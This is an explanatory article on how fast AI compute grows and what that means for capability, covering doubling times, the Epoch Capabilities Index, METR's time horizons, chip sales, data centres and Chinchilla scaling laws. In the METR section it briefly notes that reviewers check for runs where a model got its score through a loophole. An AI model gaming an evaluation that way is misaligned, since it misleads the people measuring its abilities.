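# Exponential growth in computing power and the pace of AI capability gains

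## What is growing, and how it is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on specialised chips, and the companies that build them buy many more every year. Researchers call the computing power that goes into AI *compute*, and use the word for both the number of operations and the capacity to perform them. The compute behind the leading systems has grown exponentially for years. The companies also keep retraining the assistants they have already released, partly on records of what users do with them. People often claim that exponential growth in compute and continual retraining together produce gains so fast that nobody can see far ahead.

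Some parts of that claim could be true and others false. Compute might account for nearly all of the improvement, with the retraining adding only small refinements. Usage might matter mostly because it brings in money for more chips. Fast growth can also be predictable. A savings account with a fixed interest rate grows exponentially, and anyone can calculate what its balance will be in twenty years.

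### Yearly factors and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. At 5× a year it reaches 5 times its starting size after one year, 25 times after two and 125 times after three. The doubling time expresses the same rate differently. With a yearly factor g, the quantity multiplies by g^(m/12) over m months. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

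months to double = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln 2 is about 0.693. Three rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard kept by a research institute that collects data on the industry, serve as worked cases. "Frontier" models are the most advanced of their day.

| Quantity | Yearly factor g | ln g | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | 1.609 | 5.2 months |
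| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 0.916 | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.399 | 21 months, or 1.7 years |

Doubling time is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so doubling the factor does not halve the doubling time. A quantity that grows 2.5× a year doubles in about 9 months, and one that grows 5× a year doubles in 5.2 months. Modest differences in the yearly factor become large over several years. In three years, a quantity grows 125-fold at 5× a year, about 16-fold at 2.5×, and only 3.3-fold at 1.49×.

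### How a company makes and serves an assistant

The computing power used for AI comes mainly from chips in data centres. Chip generations differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

The developer runs *pretraining* on those chips. A neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, receives text from books, websites and computer code and predicts each next fragment. An algorithm measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. The size of the training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that this takes. The resulting model continues text plausibly, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style.

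*Post-training* turns this into an assistant. Developers usually train the model first on examples of good replies, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs, each output gets a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A program can assign the score by checking a mathematical answer or running code. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, notes that anything a program can grade can be used for this kind of training, and that developers use a great deal of such material.

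No program can check whether a reply was tactful or useful, so developers collect people's ratings, or their choices between two replies, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. Its predictions are the scores used in training. A company can also treat a user's thumbs-up or abandoned conversation as a rating. The data are *on-policy* if the rated replies came from the same version of the model that is now in training.

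The company then releases the model, though it may first run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. Running the finished model to produce replies is called *inference*, and each reply uses more compute. Conversations ordinarily don't change the model's parameters until the company collects the records and trains the model again, so "continual" retraining means a sequence of separate updates.

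The chips therefore serve several purposes, and growth rates may differ between them. Training compute is the total used to train one model. Experimental compute is used for trial runs of new methods, most of which customers never see. Inference compute serves users. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines the first two as research and development compute and excludes inference. In its model, capability depends on *effective compute*, AC, the product of training compute C and a factor A for the quality of the methods. A improves at a rate that depends on experimental compute, so the FLOP count of a released model omits some of the compute that helped improve it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also assume that the search for better methods is limited by compute rather than by the supply of researchers, an assumption they call contestable.

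Training compute and inference compute are harder to separate in practice than by definition. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate huge numbers of outputs, which is mechanically inference but counts as training. Many current models can also use more inference compute on a hard question by working through it at length before they reply, so part of what looks like a better model may be more compute per answer.

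### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Older models, however, would all have scored zero on a test hard enough for today's models. Tracking progress over a long period therefore requires combining results from several benchmarks.

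The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out in work that Google DeepMind funded. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. It scores 88% when α(C − D) is 2 and 12% when α(C − D) is −2. When α is large, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

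No model needs to have been tested on every benchmark. If one model was tested on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another on the medium and a hard one, the medium benchmark links both models and all three benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and used a computer to search for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced the scores. The calculation didn't use release dates or training compute, so the result can be compared with either without having been derived from it.

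The formula uses C and D only through their difference, so adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty doesn't change its predictions. Neither does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by it. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them for the published index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Adding new results can shift past scores slightly.

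A single number per model is a simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which inflates its score. The scores are also statistically uncertain. In one edition of the table, Epoch AI gives the first GPT-4 a score of 125.8 with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, nearly as wide as the gap between the two anchor models.

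### METR's time horizon

METR's measure is based on how long tasks take humans. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's suite of over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable human times. It gives each AI model a *scaffold*, software that lets the model use tools and act over many steps, and runs the model about six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score through a loophole.

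For each model METR fits another S-shaped curve, this time for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. Written in the same form as the ECI, with t for the length of a task, it is

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where h and β are the numbers to find. At t = h the chance is 50%, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR reads an 80% horizon off the same curve, at a shorter task length. With only two adjustable numbers, the 80% figure is not a fully independent measurement.

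Despite its name, the horizon does not measure how long a model can work unattended, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Nor does a model have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

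Fitting the curve requires tasks that a model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, and there are fewer and fewer tasks that the best models fail. METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in its January 2026 revision, but still calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Choices in the analysis also affect recent models' estimates more. For example, METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.

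Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too contrived, and the human sample too small and biased, for the graph to tell us much about real work. METR accepts much of the criticism of the tasks. They have clear goals and automatic scoring, which few jobs have, and METR's own follow-up work found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. This is a strong reason to distrust the number of hours as a measure of what models can do in real jobs, but a weaker reason to distrust comparisons between models that faced the same tasks. Measuring the pace of AI progress mostly depends on those comparisons.

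### Why one measure rises in a line and the other exponentially

METR's formula has the same form as the ECI's, with ln h in place of capability and ln t in place of difficulty. The ECI therefore behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon, so adding a fixed amount to the ECI is like multiplying a time horizon by a fixed factor.

Ho and colleagues checked whether this holds in practice. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, tested it on the others, and found a close match (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). In their units, with the horizon in minutes,

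time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Each doubling of the horizon therefore corresponds to a gain of ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19 units of capability. Their table puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. That gap of 0.84 units equals 20 points on the ECI, so one doubling is about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI's own rule of thumb, from when the index launched, is 5 points. Steady growth in the ECI and regular doublings of the time horizon can therefore describe the same progress, just as an earthquake's magnitude rises by one when its energy multiplies by about thirty.

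The claim that capabilities grow exponentially therefore means little without a unit. Twice as many FLOP is twice as much arithmetic, but a score of 150 on Epoch AI's scale is not some percentage more capable than 130, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Time horizons are measured in hours, specifically the hours that people new to a project take to do a particular kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and it warns that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that a company can automate.

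*How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential is partly an artefact, because once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the trend. This seems half right. METR chose the logarithmic axis, and on that axis solving one more hard task multiplies the horizon rather than adding a fixed number of minutes. But the curve doesn't determine how many months pass before a model solves that task, and the pace of the trend depends on those months.

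### The best model and the product

Neither measure describes what an ordinary user gets. Companies have models they have not released, and METR's public page covers only released ones, with gaps. In November 2026, METR reported on a review of internal data at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the review covered three recent internal models that had finished training between July and October and were not available to the public. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirms that METR received the models' benchmark scores. The trend for such models can differ from the trend for released ones, and outsiders can check only the latter.

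Each entry in Epoch AI's table is for a model at a particular setting, such as "GPT-5 (high)" or "Claude Opus 4.5 (32k thinking)". The label gives the effort level or reasoning budget that the testers allowed. A customer on a cheaper setting may be using the same parameters with less inference compute per reply, so the entry may not reflect the performance that customer gets.

Users may also fail to notice gains they do receive. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) relays a report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, increasingly found that better models made little difference to the average user, because existing models already answered that user's questions well enough. That year's advances were most visible in coding agents, which few people used. Conversely, retraining on users' ratings might make an assistant clearer or more pleasant without necessarily changing its ECI score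 or time horizon, because neither measures whether users like its replies.

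## Measured growth in chips, data centres and training runs

AI compute grows at different rates depending on whether one measures training runs, chips, spending or data centres, and people often quote one of these rates as if it applied to all of them. Nearly all the public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates them from company accounts, price reports, satellite images and the few numbers that developers disclose. Several of its series use the same chip sales data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

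### Training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The fullest account of the method is its analysis of models released up to May 2024. Epoch AI selected each model that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, then fitted a line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The slope of that line gives the yearly growth factor.

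A single straight line fitted the language models poorly, and the researchers got a better fit with a bend around mid-2020. After the bend, the ten largest models grew 5.0× a year (90% interval 3.1× to 7.3×). Growth had been faster before it, probably because early language models were small and were catching up with the largest systems in the rest of AI.

The measured rate also depends on which systems are included. For the largest models of every kind, growth after 2018 was 4.2× a year, but it falls to 3.3× with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included. These two systems for the board game Go used most of their compute to simulate games. Epoch AI recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary. Over five years, growth of 4× a year compounds to about 1,000-fold, and 5× a year to about 3,100-fold.

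Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), had the largest training run on record, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3 × 10^23. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the record rose about 1,700-fold in just over five years, or 4.3× a year. If the record grew 5× a year for another sixteen months, it would exceed 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026.

Nobody outside the companies can check whether that has happened. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models are limited from early 2025 onwards. No compute estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026 appears to be public, so the figure of 5× a year is an extrapolation for the newest models.

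OpenAI's disclosures about the data centres it uses provide some indirect evidence. Their electrical capacity was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold rise in two years, or about 4× a year. That is close to the training trend, but the same chips also serve OpenAI's users and run its experiments. Serving users took about half of the company's compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company can therefore make its largest run grow faster or slower than its total stock of chips for a few years by changing the share of chips it uses for that run.

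### Chips sold each quarter

Chip makers don't publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from revenue. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $115.3 billion two years later. Epoch AI divides each quarter's revenue among Nvidia's products, using what the company tells investors about its sales, and then divides by estimated prices. It converts the chips into H100-equivalents by comparing each type's rated peak number of 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPU v7, for instance, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

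The compute sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on data from 2022 to 2025, was 3.3× a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7× to 4.1×. That estimate averaged the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed, so the drop from 3.3× to 2.5× is not in itself evidence of a slowdown in 2026.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, doubled its compute shipments from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about a tenth of all the AI compute sold worldwide up to the end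 of 2025.

The computing capacity available to developers is the stock built up from past sales, so it can grow for a time at a different rate from quarterly sales. In 2025 the stock tripled, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, growth in the stock will also settle towards 2.5×, because recent purchases will make up most of it.

Not all the chips sold are in use. About 20 million H100-equivalents had reached buyers by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

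### What a dollar buys

To find out how fast chips are improving for the money, Epoch AI takes all the AI chips sold in a quarter and calculates

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units sold)

The performance figure is the chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars. For Nvidia chips, the researchers estimate what buyers paid, such as $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so the researchers use what those companies pay their manufacturers. These figures leave out most of the profit margin that Nvidia's prices include, so Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

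Average chip performance per dollar, weighted by the money spent on each chip, grew 49% a year from early 2023 to late 2025, based on an exponential fitted to the twelve quarters (90% interval 36% to 66%). Actual growth was much less even than the fitted curve. The average is measured on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1.

| Quarter | Spending on AI chips (billions of 2025 dollars) | Share spent on GB200 and GB300 | Average performance per dollar |
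|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

By mid-2024 buyers were spending seven times more per quarter, but performance per dollar had barely improved. Most of the money went on the H100 and the closely related H200, and the price fell only slightly. Some went on the H20, a weaker version Nvidia made for China, which offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Nvidia then released its Blackwell generation, and average performance per dollar rose as buyers switched. A GB200 delivers about 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and a GB300 about 2.3 times as much.

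Twelve quarters with only one change of chip generation are weak evidence for a trend. The average rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, or 40% a year, well below the fitted 49%. A longer comparison gives more support to the fitted rate. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, an increase that also works out at 49% a year over nine years.

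The growth figures above are for rated throughput, the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet. Real speed also depends on software, the network between chips and how quickly data arrive from memory, because a processor sits idle while it waits for data. Usable capacity can therefore grow faster or slower than the ratings. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run models on long, multi-step tasks had grown 4.6× in a year, while rated 8-bit compute had grown only 2.6×.

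The measure also leaves out the gain from using fewer bits per number. A chip that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can typically perform about twice as many operations per second, but its rating stays the same because the rating is operations per second multiplied by bits. A developer that switches therefore gets more FLOP per dollar than the 49% trend implies. Epoch AI believes the major developers now widely train with 8-bit numbers.

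### The largest data centre

Developers usually train a large model on chips in one place, so the size of the largest data centre matters separately from total chip sales. Epoch AI estimates a site's power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, then calculates how much computing power the site could support using the chips its owner mostly uses. A few owners have disclosed their chip counts.

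The researchers fitted a line to the ten successive records for the largest site between August 2024 and May 2026. The record rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents to 760,000, and the fitted rate is 3.3× a year, or a doubling every seven months. The trend is rough because it rests on only ten points, and especially because the researchers expect a fifth of the capacity estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.3. When they randomly altered the data 1,000 times to reflect such errors, 90% of the fitted rates fell between 2.3× and 5.1× a year.

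They may also have missed a large site outside the United States, where they have looked less closely. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* makes a missed site in China less likely. It puts Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee.

Colossus 2 is now the largest data centre by computing power, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In June, Epoch AI had projected 1.1 million for July. It also expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so the maximum will probably change little for about a year. Meta's Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Epoch AI calls this a return to trend, though growth of 3.3× a year since August 2024 would give about 5.3 million by then.

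### Better chips or more money

A company can train with more compute by spending more or by getting more compute for each dollar, and the two multiply:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

Epoch AI puts the growth in training costs at 3.5× a year. Multiplied by 1.49, this gives 5.2×, very near the measured 5×. To divide the credit, one takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

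ln 3.5 + ln 1.49 = 1.25 + 0.40 = 1.65

Better chips account for 0.40 of the 1.65, or about 24%, and higher spending for the other 76%. The interval for growth in performance per dollar runs from 36% to 66% a year, which puts the share from better chips between 20% and 29%.

The match between 5.2× and 5× is partly luck. The training trend starts in 2020 and the price data in 2023, and Epoch AI's dashboard gives no time period or uncertainty interval for the 3.5×. Shorter number formats add FLOP that the price series doesn't count. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their chips, and rents don't always follow purchase prices. According to Epoch AI, the hourly rent for an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 because demand exceeded supply. These problems probably don't change the main result, that most of the growth comes from spending. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion for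 training compute since 2010, which grew 4.4× a year.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* finds that putting more chips into each training cluster has probably contributed the most to growth in training compute since 2018. Longer training runs and better chips also contributed.

Training compute grows about 5× a year, doubling roughly every five months. This is much faster than Moore's law, to which people sometimes attribute the growth of AI compute. Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 1.41× a year. Over ten years, that rate gives 32-fold growth, while 5× a year gives nearly 10 million-fold. The performance per dollar of AI chips doubles every 1.7 years, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. That is similar to the rate in Moore's law, though transistor counts and performance per dollar aren't directly comparable.

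Moore's law, or a similar trend, could account for the growth in training compute that comes from better chips, but not for the rest. If companies froze their training budgets, training compute would still grow about 49% a year, but it would take four years to grow as much as it recently has in one. Whether the 5× annual growth continues therefore depends mostly on budgets.

### How long training can outgrow the chip supply

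Training compute has grown 5× a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3× a year. The largest runs have therefore used a growing share of the world's chips, and their compute cannot keep growing faster than the chip stock indefinitely.

A single training run is still far below that ceiling. At their rated 8-bit speed, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could have performed all of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 training operations in about four and a half hours. But no developer has all of those chips or gets anything like their rated speed. A developer would reach the limit of its own chips first, and its largest run has to share those with experiments and users.

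The leading developers' fleets have also been growing faster than the world's stock. If a group of developers has a share s of the world's compute, and its fleet grows by a factor d each year while the world's stock grows by w, it would hold everything after

years = ln(1/s) / ln(d/w)

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, they would hold all of it in 5.6 years if their compute grew 4× a year and the world's stock grew 3×. If growth in the world's stock settled at 2.5× a year, the rate at which chip sales have grown since 2024, it would take 3.4 years. Both figures are upper limits on how long this faster growth can last, since Google, Meta and many smaller users will not hand over all their chips.

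After that, the leading developers can grow only as fast as the chip industry. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining growth of 4× a year would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, computing power would grow more slowly but would not stop growing, because even at constant spending companies would add chips every year, and each year's chips would be better than the last.

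Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth in the computing power of the hardware used in frontier training runs at only about 2.4× a year. The rest of the growth in training compute has to come from running that hardware for longer or using more of its capacity. Neither can keep increasing for many years, because a chip cannot exceed its peak speed and a run that lasts for years would finish with hardware and methods that competitors had already replaced.

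### Power, memory and building time

According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and its computing capacity has doubled every seven months. This is growth of about 2.3× and 3.3× a year, so rated compute per watt at the largest sites has grown about 1.4× a year. More efficient chips have slowed the growth in electricity demand but have not come close to stopping it.

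The largest sites now draw nearly a gigawatt each. If that demand doubled every ten months for another four years, it would reach about 28 gigawatts, enough for more than 20 million American homes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of over 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025, extrapolated slower growth and projected that the leading system in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. The threefold difference in power comes almost entirely from the assumed growth rate, and I put little weight on either figure. Still, even the lower figure is several times what OpenAI's entire fleet drew at the end of 2025.

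AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists findings from 2026 that memory makes up nearly two-thirds of AI chips' component costs and that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown 4.1× a year. A memory shortage would limit sales of finished chips even if factories could make enough processors.

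It is harder to tell how close that shortage is. Memory could account for a high share of costs because it is scarce, or just because each new chip contains more of it. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing demand with what suppliers can make. Epoch AI does this by estimating how much memory, packaging capacity and processor silicon went into the chips sold each quarter, then assigning those components to the earlier quarter in which manufacturers probably used them, since finished chips usually sell weeks or months later. The comparison covers only the chip package, so it leaves out shortages of servers, cooling systems or power connections that may delay the use of finished chips.

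Building time is easier to observe because satellites can photograph construction sites. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so most of the sites that could set a record in 2028 must already be under way. Outsiders can therefore forecast the largest data centre a year or two ahead with some confidence. Some builders are faster. In Epoch AI's records, Colossus 2 went from no computing capacity in February 2025 to about 280,000 H100-equivalents by that October. After reviewing every known site that might take the record, the researchers concluded that the size of the largest data centre is unlikely to grow faster than the present trend through 2028. They consider delays more likely than faster growth.

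A developer could get around the limit on any one site by linking several sites for a single training run. Epoch AI describes this as uncommon so far, and the demonstrations have been smaller than frontier training runs.

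## Scaling experiments on what a model gains from more compute

Scaling experiments measure how much a model improves when researchers train it with more compute. They train many models by the same method, vary only the number of parameters, the amount of text or the total compute, and fit a curve to the models' errors. Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of compute, because developers changed their methods and data while they were buying more chips.

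The error is usually the *loss* in predicting text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the loss is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is a half and 2.3 when p is a tenth. Researchers average the loss over a large sample of text.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

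Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.050, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11%. Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth 40-fold had only a slight effect on the loss.

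"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers built much larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of the model's size.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments they fixed nine compute budgets, between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of different sizes on each. A larger model uses more compute per token, so it trains on less text for the same budget. On every budget, the smallest and largest models had higher loss than those in between. As the budget grew, the model size and amount of text that gave the lowest loss grew at about the same rate. With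 ten times the compute, the best model has about 3.2 times as many parameters and trains on about 3.2 times as much text.

The disagreement came partly from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers lower it as a run approaches its planned end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and measured some losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to stop at that point would have reached a lower loss, so training on less text looked less effective than it was.

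Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, over four times as much text as Gopher was trained on. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks and took less compute to run.

### The formula and its exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one equation:

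L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite training text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to their experimental results. The *reducible error* is L − E, the part of the loss that more compute can remove.

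A second equation, C ≈ 6ND, gives the approximate number of operations C needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or about 2N operations in total. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more, so training takes about 6N operations per token.

To find the best split of a budget C, replace D with C/(6N) and choose the N that makes the reducible error smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

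α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the best split, the two error terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio however large the budget is. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Substituting these into the two error terms shows that both shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

The published values were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so γ = 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.154) = 0.70, which removes 30% of it. A year in which compute grows fivefold multiplies it by 5^(−0.154) = 0.78, which removes 22%.

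Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) questioned these values in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Hoffmann and colleagues had not published their raw data, so Besiroglu's team recovered data from 245 training runs using the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The original equation fitted this data badly and implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the main cause was their fitting program, which had stopped before it found the best values. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the printed equation even worse.

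The new fit gave α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and its best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. The exponent γ rises to 0.178, so ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible error and a year at 5× removes 25%. The correction changes the best ratio a lot but the gain from compute only modestly. The corrected equation also accounts for Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Error from finite size | Error from finite training | Predicted loss |
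|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Most of Gopher's reducible error came from too little training, so Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text, did better on a similar budget. Chinchilla's reducible error is about 0.157, or 8% of its loss. Ten times the compute would remove a third of this error but lower the total loss by less than 3%. Percentage cuts in reducible error can therefore sound larger than the change in total loss. But nobody knows in advance how much a small change in loss matters in practice.

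Applying the equation to current models means extrapolating far, since Grok 4's training run was nearly 900 times the size of Chinchilla's. A good fit inside the measured range doesn't guarantee a good forecast outside it. On one collection of training runs tested in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.995), but its errors far outside the fitted range were about three times as large as those inside. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that choices about the formula, the training setup and the fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions. It also found that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work.

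Companies that serve many users have another reason to depart from the formula. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters that will process 200 billion tokens for its users. A model with 5.4 billion parameters trained on a third more text can reach the same loss while using 2.6% less compute for training and use combined. The saving grows with the number of users, so a popular assistant may run on a smaller model than the largest its developer could have trained.

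### A steady gain needs exponentially growing compute

Under this law, a developer whose compute grows 5× a year removes the same share of the reducible error each year, between 22% and 25%. A developer that adds a fixed amount of compute each year removes a shrinking share. Suppose it starts with one unit of compute and adds four units a year. In the first year, its compute grows fivefold and its reducible error falls by 22%. In the fifth year, its compute grows from 17 units to 21 and its reducible error falls by 3%.

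Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times as much compute with the original exponent and about 50 times as much with the corrected one. If compute grows 5× a year, it doubles in five months, but halving the error takes 2.8 years with the original exponent or 2.4 with the corrected one. If compute grew only by the 49% a year that comes from better chips, the error would fall by 6% or 7% a year.

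Exponential growth in compute therefore does not by itself imply exponential growth in capability. Under the law, when compute grows exponentially, the gap between the error and its floor shrinks by the same percentage each year. Whether capability rises in a straight line or exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, as with the ECI and the time horizon.

This also explains why people draw opposite conclusions from the same law. Pessimists emphasize that each further gain takes several times more compute than the last, while optimists point out that developers have kept providing it for years. Both are right, and the law doesn't predict how long developers will continue. It also assumes a fixed method, so any gains from better methods are additional.

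### Reinforcement learning

Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning. When a program checks the answers, researchers usually measure the *pass rate*, the share of attempts that are correct. The pass rate can't exceed 100%, so its curve against compute has to flatten somewhere.

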